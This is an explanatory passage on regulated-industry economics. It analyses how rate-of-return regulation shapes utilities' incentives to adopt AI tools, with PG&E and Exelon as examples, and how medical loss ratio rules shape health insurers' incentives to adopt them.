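So the utility gains $26 million from one tool and loses at least $7 million from the other, although customers would welcome either one equally. The loss is small compared with the $105 million the second tool saves, and a modest payment to the utility would offset it. Without such a payment, the utility has no financial reason to look for the second tool.

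Regulatory lag can change the comparison for a few years. A utility that builds between rate cases earns nothing on the new asset until prices change, unless its state lets it collect the cost sooner, so avoiding the project spares it that wait. If the regulator has already included a planned project's cost in prices, a utility that uses software instead keeps the money it collects for the project until the next review.

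The same software can also raise or lower capital spending. A program that inspects photographs of utility poles will find some that can safely stay up for another decade and some that need replacing now. Only the replacements add to the rate base, so a utility that earns more than its cost of equity has a reason to act faster on them than on the postponements, even if the software is equally good at identifying both.

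### What better use of the grid does to earnings

Hledik and colleagues modeled an illustrative utility with a peak demand of 3,000 megawatts that has to serve another 1,000 megawatts, half of it for large users such as data centers. In one case, the utility builds everything it needs. In the other, half of the large users' new demand can connect without new construction because those users cut back at busy times or generate their own power. The utility also pays for 500 megawatts of batteries, flexible demand and similar measures. Many of these measures rely on forecasting and automatic control, though the study is not specifically about AI.

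| | No growth | Growth, mainly by building | Growth, with better use of the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of generating capacity in use | 43% | 44% | 53% |
| Average price per kilowatt-hour | 14.0¢ | 14.2¢ | 13.5¢ |
| Utility's yearly earnings | $317m | $435m | $390m |
| Return on equity | 9.8% | 9.8% | 10.1% |
| Years to connect new customers | – | 5 to 10 | 1 to 5 |

Customers pay 4.8% less per unit when the utility makes better use of the grid instead of building, a saving of about $120 million a year based on the study's sales figures. Shareholders earn $45 million a year less, and would earn even less without the study's assumption that they receive 10% of the net savings from the flexible measures.

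The $45 million overstates shareholders' loss, because they also invest less. The study's figures imply that using the grid better requires roughly $560 million less of their money. If the authorized return is two points above the cost of equity, they lose about $11 million a year by not investing that money, and the 10% share of savings returns about $10 million. If the gap is four points, they lose about $22 million, and the same share covers less than half of the loss. The payment needed to offset a utility's loss therefore depends on the size of this gap, the same uncertain number that determines its excess returns.

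The results are an illustration based on one plausible utility. The model puts all the growth in a single year, assumes new capacity costs 30% more than old, and charges new customers prices based on average past costs. A higher price for data centers would protect other customers even if the utility built all the new capacity. GridLab and the Utilize Coalition sponsored the study, and Latitude Media reports that the coalition promotes state laws on grid use.

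The last row of the table shows a reason for a utility to like these tools. If it can connect a data center in two years instead of seven, it sells more power sooner and is less likely to lose the customer. Earnings grow in both cases. A utility that cannot get transformers fast enough may not be giving up any construction by using the tools.

### How utilities treat these tools

Fifty-one investor-owned utility companies plan at least $1.4 trillion of capital spending through 2030, according to a review by PowerLines, a group that tracks energy bills. That is 21% more than in the previous year's five-year plans. PowerLines says utilities do not always fully consider cheaper options, such as energy efficiency or technology that gets more out of existing lines, and that regulation often fails to reward these options.

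Past spending also tilts toward capital. Wiser and colleagues report that from 2014 to 2024, investor-owned utilities' yearly capital spending on distribution rose by $27.6 billion after inflation, while spending on operations and maintenance rose by $4.1 billion. Capital bias might explain some of the difference, but equipment prices have also risen much faster than inflation, and utilities have been replacing old lines and strengthening them against storms. Neither study counts the software that utilities turned down because it would have shrunk the rate base, so the size of this effect is unknown.

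Even when a utility installs such technology, customers may have to wait for the benefit. Wiser and colleagues find that regulators often track how many devices a utility has installed rather than how much construction it has avoided. A utility that owns the sensors and computers can earn a return on them and still build the line they were supposed to make unnecessary.

Some states, including Illinois and Maryland, now require utilities to compare alternatives in their distribution plans before they build. Georgia's regulator approved the first steps of a system for coordinating batteries and other small power sources, and postponed a decision on the rest. A regulator can require these comparisons without changing the utility's incentives, but it needs enough expertise to judge whether software could make a new line unnecessary.

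## Operating savings that make room for utility investment

A utility that uses AI to cut its wage bill normally loses the saving at the next price review. It can keep part of the benefit by proposing new investments to the regulator at the same time. If the saving lowers bills by as much as the investments raise them, customers see no change. The utility has then replaced spending on wages, which earned it no return, with assets that earn a return for decades.

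Executives at CMS Energy, a Michigan utility company, say that operating savings create "headroom" for investment. Patti Poppe ran CMS before she became chief executive of PG&E, northern California's main utility, which built its financial plan on the same idea.

### What $10 million of savings can pay for

Suppose a new asset lasts 20 years. Shareholders supply half the money at a 10% return, and lenders supply the other half at 4%. In its first year, the asset costs customers 5% of its price in depreciation and 7% in returns, or 12% altogether.

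At the review, the regulator takes the AI tool's $10 million off operating costs. The utility can then add $83 million of assets without changing the revenue requirement, because 12% of $83 million is $10 million. About $4.2 million of that repays part of the asset's price, $1.7 million is interest, and $4.2 million goes to shareholders. The general formula is

new assets = S / (1/N + s + t)

S is the yearly saving, N is the asset's life in years, s is the authorized return on the rate base, and t is the income tax that customers pay per dollar of assets. The first row below leaves out tax, and each later row changes one assumption.

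| Assumption | First-year cost of $100 of assets | Assets that the saving supports | Shareholders' first-year return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-year asset, 10% return on equity | $12.0 | $83m | $4.2m |
| Income tax at 21% | $13.3 | $75m | $3.8m |
| 40-year asset | $9.5 | $105m | $5.3m |
| 10-year asset | $17.0 | $59m | $2.9m |
| 8% return on equity | $11.0 | $91m | $3.6m |
| Half the saving goes to lower bills | $12.0 | $42m | $2.1m |

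A given operating saving supports more investment when the assets last longer, so a utility with limited room to raise bills has a reason to prefer poles and wires to computers.

Shareholders invest about $42 million to earn the $4.2 million, so their real gain again depends on the cost of equity. Over its life, the investment is worth about $5 million to them if the cost of equity is 8%, and about $12 million if it is 6%. Either amount is in addition to the $26 million that the utility keeps if it waits three years for the review.

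Bills stay level only in the first year and then fall. The tool keeps saving $10 million a year, while the asset's annual cost to customers drops as they pay it off, from $9.7 million in the second year to $4.5 million in the twentieth. At a 7% discount rate, 20 years of savings are worth $106 million and the asset costs customers $83 million, so they keep about a fifth of the savings. A utility with plenty of other projects could use up that fifth too by adding a little more to the rate base each year.

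The swap is riskier for customers if the saving is temporary. If the AI supplier raises its price after five years and the saving disappears, customers still owe $8.5 million for the asset in the sixth year. Their bills rise by about that much once the utility's prices catch up with its costs.

### Whether the saving causes the investment

The calculation assumes that resistance to higher bills keeps the utility from building more. If the regulator would have approved the $83 million of assets anyway, bills would have risen by $10 million without the tool, and customers have received the whole saving by avoiding that increase. Bills stay flat in both cases, so flat bills alone can't show which one applies.

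Sometimes customers' bills clearly limit how much a utility can invest. PECO, a Pennsylvania utility owned by Exelon, asked its regulator for $510 million in April 2026 and withdrew the request shortly afterwards, when Governor Josh Shapiro demanded that it do so. T&D World (2026) reports that Exelon's chief executive, Calvin Butler, told analysts three weeks later that affordability is the first thing governors and commissions in its states bring up. For a company in that position, operating savings are worth more than their dollar amount because they may determine whether a project goes ahead.

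PG&E ran into a different limit, a shortage of investors' money. In February 2026 it saw perhaps $5 billion of possible investment beyond its $73 billion plan, but its finance chief said the company's valuation did not support a larger plan, according to Utility Dive (2026). In September, after California lawmakers failed to pass the wildfire liability reform it wanted, PG&E cut its planned 2027 capital spending from $13.4 billion to $11.4 billion. Good (2026), reporting for S&P Global, adds that the company also stopped giving spending and growth plans beyond 2027 during a strategic review of 12 to 18 months. While the shortage lasts, another $10 million of AI savings probably won't lead to more building.

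A long list of waiting projects also gives utilities less reason to resist software that avoids construction. If PG&E uses AI to avoid building one substation, it can spend the money on the next project in line, and its shareholders lose nothing. Capital bias should therefore discourage the use of such software most at utilities that are short of things to build, and few US utilities are in that position now.

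### What PG&E and Exelon report

PG&E's *2025 Fourth Quarter and Full Year Earnings* (2026), an investor presentation, gives the plan as it stood before September. Non-fuel operating costs would fall 2% to 4% a year. The company would invest $73 billion from 2026 to 2030, raising its rate base from $69 billion to $106 billion, and earnings per share would grow at least 9% a year from 2027. A month later, PG&E told its regulator in *2026 SB 695 Report IOU Recommendations to Limit Cost and Rate Increases* (2026) that customers' bills would grow no more than 3% a year through 2028.

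The September cut has not changed the near-term profit forecast. PG&E (2026) reaffirmed its 2026 and 2027 guidance in October, and dpa-AFX's *PG&E Reaffirms 2026 And 2027 Non-GAAP Core EPS Guidance* (2026) gives the 2027 range as $1.78 to $1.82 a share, about 9% above 2026. Most of a utility's earnings come from assets it already owns, so spending $2 billion less in one year has little effect on that year's profit.

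Operating savings alone could not have paid for this plan. PG&E expected net savings of $160 million to $300 million a year. If each year's savings last, five years of them would cut annual costs by $0.8 billion to $1.5 billion by 2030. At 12%, another $37 billion of rate base costs customers roughly $4.4 billion a year. The savings would cover about a fifth to a third of that. For much of the rest, PG&E was counting on cheaper borrowing and on selling more electricity, especially to data centers.

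The slides also break down the operating savings. Assuming that the figures follow the order of the labels, the groups are:

| $ million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Yearly plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource management, efficiencies and insurance | 440 | 430 | 220 | 110 to 135 |
| Capital conversion | 0 | 45 | 80 | 45 to 150 |
| Planning, execution, automation and AI | 130 | 155 | 170 | 110 to 140 |
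| Cost increases | −60 | −290 | −250 | −105 to −125 |
| Net savings | 510 | 340 | 220 | 160 to 300 |

The savings category that includes AI is the steadiest, but it also covers ordinary scheduling and automation, and it was already worth $130 million in 2023. Its total is the most that PG&E could be crediting to AI, and the true figure may be far lower. PG&E told its regulator that it saved more than $950 million in operating and capital costs in 2025. The largest example was $265 million from inspecting poles with drones and by boring into the wood. Doing several jobs on one visit saved another $107 million. PG&E credits none of its examples to AI, though software may well have helped with some of them.

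PG&E (2026) reported on its July earnings call that continuous monitoring of its grid had saved more than $11 million since January 2025 by making repairs cheaper. The company hopes the monitoring will eventually let it predict every failure. The savings are close to the $10 million tool in total, though not per year, and much less than those from renegotiated contracts and better-organized crews.

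Capital conversion is a different kind of saving. PG&E's slide does not define it, but it presumably means that the company now treats as investment some work it used to charge as an expense, such as by replacing a worn part instead of repairing it. Suppose a utility moves $10 million of yearly work into the rate base this way, with 20-year lives. Operating costs fall by $10 million, and in the first year customers pay only $1.2 million for the work. But each year's work adds to the assets customers are paying for, so by the tenth year they pay more than the original $10 million, and from the twentieth they pay $17.4 million a year. Replacement may still be the better choice if it prevents later repairs. If it doesn't, customers are in effect paying 7% interest on routine maintenance, even though the company reports a saving.

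Exelon, which owns six utilities, plans to cut $350 million of costs by the end of 2027 and to invest $41.7 billion over four years. If the cuts are permanent and Exelon uses all of them as headroom, they would support about $2.9 billion of assets at 12%, or 7% of the plan. T&D World's report does not separate AI savings from other savings. Exelon's CEO, Calvin Butler, said that subsidiaries that invest less will have to cut deeper. This is nearly the reverse of the headroom argument, because the cuts would make up for profit the company can no longer earn by building, rather than make room to build more.

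Utility Dive (2026) reports that Santee Cooper, which is owned by the state of South Carolina and has no shareholders, expects Google's weather model to improve its demand forecasts and perhaps save "millions of dollars a year". Santee Cooper's finance chief said that being caught short of power on a very cold or hot day can cost up to $100,000 an hour. The utility would not disclose what its new AI software costs.

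### The case that customers still gain

Poppe has acknowledged that people find it hard to believe "you can raise profits and lower rates all at the same time". This is possible in principle. Shareholders need a return on the money they invest, and if a utility has to replace old lines anyway, customers are better off when savings elsewhere pay for the work.

According to PG&E's March filing, residential rates are also 13% below their January 2024 level, and 23% below for customers on its low-income discount. In Fortnightly Magazine's *How PG&E's Simple, Affordable Model is Powering Progress* (2025), the company expected capital investment to grow by 9% to 10% a year and bills by 2% to 4%. A year later it still planned about 9% growth in investment, but had lowered the range for bills to between zero and 3%. Some of the extra savings have therefore gone to customers, at least on paper.

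Some money goes back to customers directly. In early 2025, PG&E planned to return more than $500 million it had collected for programs but not spent. When a regulator approves money for one program and requires the utility to return what is left over, the utility can't use the remainder as headroom. If an AI tool made such a program cheaper, customers would get the whole saving. But a utility can also underspend by doing less work, such as skipping tree trimming, and refunding that money doesn't reflect an efficiency gain.

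PG&E's falling rates are weaker evidence than they look. Rates fell partly because temporary charges for past wildfire and gas safety work ended in September 2025 and January 2026, and partly because large customers' demand grew. But over a decade, rates have risen 69%, according to figures from the state's consumer advocate cited in Affordable Energy Campaign's *PG&E posts $2.6 billion in profits as it seeks 30% rate hike* (2026). The same figures show that nearly one customer in four is behind on bills. The campaign, which opposes the increase, estimates that PG&E's requests would add $70 a month to the average customer's bill by 2030.

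Bill growth of at most 3% a year would add up to about 16% over five years, well below a 30% increase by 2030. The two figures probably differ because the 30% adds up what PG&E is asking for, while the 3% is the company's forecast of bills after new customers share the costs and old charges expire. Customers won't know which was closer until the regulator rules on the requests.

### When a bill cut would have been worth more

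Customers pay $145 million over 20 years for the $83 million asset. Discounted at 7%, those payments are worth $83 million today. The investment is better for customers than a bill cut if its benefits, such as fewer outages, fewer fires or cheaper power, are worth more than $83 million today to the people paying. Higher profits alone don't show that a particular investment fails this test.

Operating savings make room for projects the utility would have dropped if each had visibly raised bills, so whether customers gain depends on what those projects return. The average benefit of the utility's whole plan is a poor measure of this because it includes work that would have happened anyway, such as replacing a failing transformer. A better test is to rank projects by benefit per dollar and assign the savings to the lowest-ranked ones. If those return 60 cents on the dollar, customers would have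 been better off with lower bills.

Another sign would be a change in a company's spending plan without a change in need. After PECO's withdrawal, Exelon removed more than $1 billion of local distribution projects from its plan and added $1.5 billion of transmission projects, raising total spending by $400 million. A company would do this if it were aiming for a certain amount of growth and choosing projects to fit. Governors also have less influence over transmission spending, because federal regulators oversee most transmission prices, usually through yearly formulas. But demand from data centers has made new transmission more valuable, so the shift could be a sensible response. The engineering studies for the added lines would help distinguish the two explanations, especially if they were done before the political dispute.

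Results after construction are the best evidence of an investment's value, though they come late. PG&E said in July that it was in its fourth year without a major fire linked to its equipment, and that reliability had improved 23% from the year before. The new assets are very valuable if they produced these gains, but weather or operating measures, such as cutting power on dangerous days, could also explain them, and the company's totals don't separate the causes. Comparing similar circuits with and without the new equipment would better isolate its effect.

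Some customers would prefer the bill cut even when the investment is justified. A household that is behind on its bills might reasonably choose $10 a month now over a sturdier grid. But the household would pay for the substation over 20 years, at an interest rate well below a credit card's, which weakens the case for the cut.

### Whether regulators can see AI savings

A regulator must know a saving exists before it can decide whether to return it to customers. In September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report on their use of AI twice a year. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) describes the rule as one of the first of its kind in the country. The first reports were due within 60 days. Utilities must list every use of AI, identify the kind of model, and submit their policies for managing AI.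 Utility Dive reports that regulators acknowledged the extent of AI use in New York's utilities "remains unclear".

The commission's main worry is safety. Its order lists false outputs, bias, privacy and cyberattacks among the risks, and the reported requirements do not include disclosing how much money each tool saves. The list of tools is still a start, because staff who know that a utility has used AI to inspect lines since 2025 can ask in the next rate case how inspection costs have changed, which they might not otherwise think to do.

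Auditors can examine costs more directly. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission's *PUC Audits Identify Millions in Savings for Pennsylvania Utilities and Consumers* (2026) reports that six audits and efficiency reviews in the year to mid-2026 found $41 million of one-time savings from earlier recommendations. The auditors projected another $7.75 million a year from new ones. PECO was among the companies they reviewed. A single tool of the size used in these examples would save more each year than all the new recommendations combined. Audits of this kind measure savings that the auditors proposed, so they could easily miss savings a utility found itself.

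The accounts do not show how much AI saved either. PG&E's savings for 2025 add up to $470 million, but cost increases offset $250 million of that, so spending fell by only $220 million. A regulator who sees a smaller drop than expected cannot tell whether the AI tool fell short or higher storm and wage costs offset its savings. The utility itself may not know. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who thinks most utilities would be unable to trace afterward what information an AI system used and why it acted as it did. Proving how many crew hours the system saved would be even harder.

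In a rate case, regulators can get around part of this by imputing a saving, which means lowering the permitted costs by the amount they expect a tool to save, whether or not it does. The obvious time to do this is when the utility asks customers to pay for the tool. If the software costs $4 million a year and the utility justified it with a forecast of $14 million in lower wages, the regulator can count both when setting prices. The utility then bears any shortfall in savings, which gives it a reason to forecast cautiously. It can also leave the tool out of the request, pay for it until the next review, and keep the savings in the meantime.

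Much can depend on the forecast in PG&E's pending case, in which the company has asked its regulator to set revenue for 2027 through 2030. Hearings were scheduled for April 2026. If the approved forecast leaves out a tool that starts saving $10 million a year in January 2027, PG&E can keep $40 million before prices reset. Consumer advocates can compare the request with PG&E's investor slides, where the company promises savings of $110 million to $140 million a year from planning, execution, automation and AI. If the request assumes less, the advocates can ask the company to explain the difference under oath.

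## Health insurers that must spend a set share of premiums on care

Health insurers propose their own premiums, whereas California's regulator sets PG&E's revenue. Many states review those premiums, and a federal formula limits the share an insurer may keep after paying for care. Because the limit is a percentage, an insurer can keep what AI saves on office work, but AI savings on medical bills may lower the amount it can charge.

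### The medical loss ratio

The medical loss ratio is the share of an insurer's premiums, after taxes and fees, that goes to medical claims and quality improvement:

medical loss ratio = (claims + quality improvement) / (premiums − taxes and fees)

eCFR's *Formula for calculating an issuer's medical loss ratio*, from the federal government's online code of regulations, also adjusts premiums for transfers such as the payments that insurers with healthier customers make to insurers with sicker ones. Quality improvement means spending intended to make patients healthier, such as programs that keep them from returning to the hospital. It is a small category, though an insurer would gain by fitting its AI tools into it.

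Suppose an insurer collects $1,050 million in premiums and pays $50 million in taxes and fees, $780 million in claims and $20 million for quality improvement. Its medical loss ratio is (780 + 20) / (1,050 − 50), or 80%. Analysts often divide claims by premiums instead, which gives 74% here. An insurer can therefore meet an 80% minimum even if its published ratio is well below 80%.

States may set minimums above the federal 80% and 85%, according to CustomsMobile's *Minimum medical loss ratio*, a copy of the federal rules. An insurer calculates a separate ratio for each state and market, so it can owe rebates in one state while losing money in another. Each ratio combines data from the latest three years.

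An insurer that falls short of the required share multiplies the shortfall by the latest year's premiums, after taxes and adjustments, and refunds that amount to its customers by the end of the following September. In the regulation's example, which FindLaw reproduces, an insurer with a ratio of 75% refunds 5% of its adjusted premiums. A customer who paid $2,000 receives $92.50, which is 5% of the $1,850 left after taxes and adjustments.

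The rules add points to a small insurer's ratio because a few very expensive patients can swing it. An insurer with 10,000 person-years of coverage over the three years adds 2.6 percentage points. One with fewer than 1,000 person-years passes automatically.

Self-funded employer plans, where the insurer only handles the paperwork, fall outside the rule. Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's Medicare program, has its own 85% minimum. Insurers report on it each year under the *Medical Loss Ratio (MLR) Report Filing Instructions for Contract Year (CY) 2025* (2026) from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare. Those that fall short repay the government, not the patients. For Medicaid, the program for people with low incomes, states must set their payments to private plans so that the plans can expect to spend at least 85% on care. Each state decides whether to take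 money back from a plan that spends less.

### A $10 million saving at the 80% limit

Suppose an insurer collects $1,000 million in premiums after taxes and fees, pays $800 million in claims, spends $150 million on administration and keeps $50 million as profit. Its claims are exactly 80% of those premiums, and it would charge more if the rule allowed it.

| $ million | Premiums | Claims | Administration | Rebate | Profit | Customers' gain |
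|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 1,000 | 800 | 150 | 0 | 50 | – |
| Saves 10 on administration | 1,000 | 800 | 140 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Saves 10 on claims and lowers premiums | 987.5 | 790 | 150 | 0 | 47.5 | 12.5 |
| Saves 10 on claims and pays a rebate | 1,000 | 790 | 150 | 10 | 50 | 10 |

An insurer that must spend a minimum share of premiums on claims can charge at most its claims divided by that share. At an 80% minimum, the limit is $1.25 in premiums for each dollar of claims, so each dollar saved on claims lowers the limit by $1.25 and the insurer's profit by 25 cents. At an 85% minimum, the figures are about $1.18 and 18 cents. Administrative costs don't affect the limit, so the insurer keeps everything it saves on administration.

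The insurer does better by leaving its premiums alone and paying a rebate, because it still collects $1,000 million and may keep $200 million of that for overhead and profit. But it may not be able to do this for long. People compare insurers by their premiums, not by rebates that might arrive a year later, and a state that reviews next year's premiums can see that claims have fallen.

Pooling three years of results delays the rebates. If the tool saves $10 million on claims every year and premiums stay at $1,000 million, the pooled ratio falls only to 79.7% in the first year. The insurer returns $3.3 million that year and keeps $6.7 million. It returns $6.7 million in the second year and the full $10 million from the third year on. Its total gain is worth about $9 million today, roughly what a utility gains when its prices fall one year after it makes a permanent saving of the same size.

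An insurer at the limit would therefore pay up to $10 million every year for a tool that saves $10 million a year on administration. For a tool that saves the same amount on claims, it would pay at most about $9 million in total, however long the tool lasts.

The limit can also discourage insurers from continuing to control costs. Suppose an insurer pays $790 million in claims and a $10 million rebate every year, and spends $4 million on staff who check medical bills and cut claims by $10 million. If it disbands the team, claims rise to $800 million, the rebate disappears and profit rises by the $4 million it no longer spends on staff. Customers lose their rebates, though some patients gain if the extra money pays for treatment that the team would have refused.

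### Insurers above the limit and self-funded plans

An insurer that sells to large employers might collect $1,000 million in premiums and spend $900 million on claims and $80 million on administration, leaving a profit of $20 million. It spends 90% of premiums on claims, well above the 85% minimum, so its claims could fall by $50 million before it reached the limit. A $10 million saving in either claims or administration would therefore raise its profit to $30 million. Customers would receive none of that saving until a competitor offered a lower premium or employers negotiated one at renewal.

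In a self-funded plan, the employer pays the claims, so it receives any saving on them immediately. The insurer keeps any saving on paperwork until the employer negotiates a lower fee.

| | Who first receives a saving on administration | Who first receives a saving on claims |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer at its minimum ratio | Insurer | Customers |
| Insurer well above the minimum | Insurer | Insurer |
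| Self-funded employer plan | Insurer | Employer |

The insurer is the first to gain from cheaper administration in every case, so the limit matters mainly for savings on claims.

### What insurers did when the limit arrived

The Affordable Care Act's 80% and 85% minimums took effect in 2011. In *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance*, Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2019) used the change to test whether such minimums raise costs.

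Their model starts with a monopoly insurer that charges p per dollar of coverage and pays c in claims for it. The insurer can lower c by bargaining harder with hospitals or checking bills, but that effort costs it ψ. If customers buy q(p) of coverage, its profit is

profit = (p − c) × q(p) − ψ

The rule requires c/p to be at least k. When the limit binds, p equals c/k, and the formula becomes

profit = (1 − k) × p × q(p) − ψ

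The insurer now keeps a fixed share of its premium revenue. Holding down claims lowers its price, which benefits the insurer only if the lower price attracts enough business to raise total revenue. The model therefore predicts less effort to control claims and higher total claims, while premiums could rise or fall. Cicala and colleagues point out that this is Averch and Johnson's problem with one input.

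Cicala and colleagues tested the prediction with the annual reports that insurers file for each state and market, from 2005 to 2013. In 2010, 52% of people with individual policies had an insurer whose ratio was below 80%. Because one lucky year can make an insurer's ratio look low, they averaged each insurer's ratio over 2006 to 2010. In the individual market, 54 insurers in their 2010 data fell below the minimum, with an average ratio of 71%. They compared these with 125 insurers that were above the minimum or were nonprofits, which the rule did not yet penalize. They then measured how much the two groups diverged after 2010, beyond any difference in their earlier trends.

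| Change at affected insurers, individual market | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | One estimate for all three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical loss ratio (percentage points) | +6.6 | +8.2 | +9.4 | +7.3 |
| Claims per person | +4.8% | +9.5% | +11.2% | +6.8% |
| Premiums per person | −3.6% | −1.0% | −0.8% | −2.5% |

The last column comes from a separate regression, so it is not the average of the other three. The 7.3-point rise almost closed the gap of about 8 points between these insurers and the minimum. The margin of error for claims is wide (roughly 1% to 13%), and the fall in premiums could be due to chance.

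Cicala and colleagues conclude that premiums were unaffected, which is slightly stronger than their figures support. Lower premiums accounted for more than 40% of the rise in the ratio of claims to premiums in 2011, but less than a tenth by 2013. In a second version of the test, which allows a larger effect on insurers further below the minimum, an insurer ten points short charged about 3% less over the three years, a statistically significant difference. It seems that insurers cut premiums first, because that was quick, and then let claims rise until they could charge what they had before.

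In the group market, claims rose about 2% at affected insurers and premiums did not change. The 2% figure is imprecise, partly because the reports combined plans for small and large employers, which have different spending minimums.

Claims could have risen because patients received better coverage or because insurers paid more for the same care. The data can't distinguish these explanations because they don't include deductibles or copayments. In the American Economic Association's *Capping health insurers' profit margins* (2019), Marone said that some of the increase probably lowered what patients paid themselves. Administrative costs per person fell by about 13% at affected insurers, which is consistent with less effort on bargaining and checking. But the data on these costs start in 2010, so the drop might reflect an earlier trend.

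Cicala and colleagues ruled out some other explanations for the increase in claims. Relabeling office costs as quality improvement could have had little effect, because that category was only about 1% of premiums. Administrative costs fell by perhaps $40 per person a year, too little to account for the average claims increase of about $110. Sicker new customers don't explain the increase either. Even if enrollment had grown by 20%, near the upper limit consistent with the data, the new customers would have needed to cost 42% more than existing ones to produce it. The result also holds in comparisons limited to insurers in the same state and year.

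The study measures only how affected insurers changed relative to the others. If competition led unaffected insurers to change too, the full effect could be larger or smaller than this estimate. The study ends in 2013 because the individual market changed greatly in 2014, when insurers could no longer charge sick people more. The study is therefore strong evidence that a binding limit can raise claims, but weaker evidence about how much it would raise them today.

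AI makes it cheaper to check bills and review treatment, which lowers ψ, the cost of effort in the model. However, an insurer at the limit still keeps little or none of the savings from the claims it avoids.

### How often the limit binds now

Large-employer insurers have mostly spent well above the required minimum share of premiums on care. Chen, Grabowski and Trish (2025), in *Medical Loss Ratio's Role in the Large Group Insurer Market*, studied the federal filings of about 500 insurers covering more than 40 million people. The average medical loss ratio was 90.0% from 2014 to 2020 and 91.8% in 2021. Monthly profit per person was about $10 in 2020, $1.70 in 2021 and $5.60 in 2022, on monthly premiums of more than $450. In an average year, 68 insurers with 7% of the covered people paid rebates. A Blue Cross Blue Shield insurer funded part of the study, but the figures come from forms that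 all insurers must file.

For most large-employer plans, an insurer can keep a saving on claims until competition forces it to lower premiums. Rosanes (2026), in *Group health insurer margins thinned*, reports that medical costs outpaced premiums in employer plans for a second straight year. For now, many insurers would therefore use AI savings to repair their margins.

Insurers hit the limit more often in the individual market. They owed $1.64 billion in rebates for 2024, or $192 each for 8.6 million people, according to CMS. The premium totals in the table below come from *A Brief Summary of the 2024 Health Insurance Medical Loss Ratio* (2026) by Mark Farrah Associates, a firm that sells insurance data.

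| Market, 2024 | Premiums | Rebates | Rebates as a share of premiums | People | Average rebate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | $159bn | $1,180m | 0.74% | 5.1m | $233 |
| Small employers | $74bn | $274m | 0.37% | 1.4m | $190 |
| Large employers | $276bn | $186m | 0.07% | 2.1m | $91 |

A few companies owed most of the rebates. Centene, the largest seller of individual policies, owed $834 million, about 70% of the rebates in that market. According to CMS's list of companies, two insurers owed nearly all of Alabama's $182 million. Insurers in nine states owed nothing. An insurer's own ratio in a particular state is therefore a much better guide than the national average to who gains from AI savings on claims.

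Rebates also understate how often the limit matters. As Cicala and colleagues note, an insurer that raises the share of premiums it spends on care to 80% stops paying rebates, but the limit still determines what it can charge. By 2013, many more individual policies came from insurers that spent close to 80% than before the rule.

The limit tends to constrain insurers after they have raised premiums sharply. McGough and colleagues trace the record $2.5 billion of rebates in 2020 largely to steep premium increases in 2018, when insurers were preparing for a change in federal subsidies. Rebates fell as claims caught up with premiums. In 2026, insurers expect to pay the lowest total since 2018, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Insurers set to pay out $759M in 2026 MLR rebates* (2026).

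The same sequence may be starting again. Insurers in the individual market had little left for overhead after paying claims in 2025, and then raised premiums by more than 20% for 2026. For 2027 they have proposed a median increase of 14% (Olsen 2026, *ACA premiums set to spike again in 2027*). If these increases prove larger than claims required, more insurers will reach the limit.

The three-year calculation will give insurers with high recent ratios some time before savings from AI lead to rebates. Ignoring adjustments and assuming equal premiums each year, an insurer with a 93% ratio in 2025 could average 73.5% over the next two years and owe no rebate for 2027. An AI tool that lowers its claims in those years would add to profit. The 2025 result drops out of the calculation in 2028, and the same tool could then lead to rebates instead.

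### Which savings insurers have reason to pursue

An insurer that spends only the required share of premiums on care gains from cheaper administration but not from lower claims, so it should use AI on administration first. However, the consultancy McKinsey estimates in *An AI opportunity for health insurers* that the possible savings are much smaller there, at $150 million to $300 million per $10 billion of revenue, compared with $380 million to $970 million on medical costs.

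For the insurer with $1,000 million of premiums, the savings would be $15 million to $30 million on administration and $38 million to $97 million on claims. If it were at the 80% minimum, the administrative savings would raise its $50 million profit by 30% to 60%. The medical savings would lower its profit by $10 million to $24 million if premiums followed claims down, even though they would be worth two and a half to three times as much to the country as the administrative savings. An insurer well above the minimum would want both, at least until its ratio fell to the minimum.

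These estimates describe what insurers could do rather than what they have done, and they are probably too high as forecasts. McKinsey advises insurers on such projects, and it says in a footnote that both ends of the range assume an insurer adopts every available tool, which it calls unlikely in practice.

Industry comments do put administration first. Paul Markovich, who runs Blue Shield of California's parent company, Ascendiun, expects AI eventually to remove a lot of administrative cost from the system, according to Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable*. But an insurer might start with administration for reasons unrelated to the limit. Software that sorts mail or answers routine questions is easier to introduce than software that judges treatment, and its mistakes do less harm to patients. A better test would compare AI spending by insurers close to the limit with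 AI spending by insurers well above it.

The bank UBS doubts that insurers will keep their administrative savings. According to Axios, the bank's 2026 report predicts that the gains will be "competed away over time" and reinvested in other ways. UBS reasons that no insurer will gain an advantage because all are pursuing the same efficiencies.

How long this takes probably depends on the market. In Cicala and colleagues' data from 2005 to 2010, the average person with an individual policy lived in a state where about four insurers sold such policies, compared with about twelve for group coverage. In the large-employer market, Chen and colleagues found that the five largest insurers' share of customers rose from 73% in 2014 to 79% in 2022, counting all Blue Cross Blue Shield companies as one.

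Competition over administrative savings could also let insurers keep some savings on claims. Suppose the insurer at 80% saves $10 million on administration and competitors force it to cut premiums by the same amount, to $990 million. Claims are still $800 million, so the ratio rises to 80.8%. The insurer can then cut claims by $8 million before it reaches the limit again, and keep that money until competitors respond. If UBS is right about administration, insurers should become more interested in tools that reduce claims.

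### Why insurers also use AI to hold down claims

Most insurers have good reason to restrain claims because they already spend more than the required share of premiums on care, so lower claims can raise their profits. Most people with workplace coverage are in self-funded plans, where employers see every dollar of claims and can switch insurers. An insurer that builds a tool for checking bills in those plans can use it on its other policies at little extra cost.

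Lower claims may also help an insurer attract customers by allowing it to cut premiums. If an insurer at the 80% limit saves $10 million on claims and lowers premiums by 1.25%, its profit falls from $50 million to $47.5 million with the same number of customers. To make up the loss, it needs about 1.3% more customers if its administrative costs stay fixed, or about 5.3% more if they grow in proportion to enrollment. AI that lets the same staff serve more customers moves the insurer toward the lower figure, so automating administration can also make claims savings more attractive.

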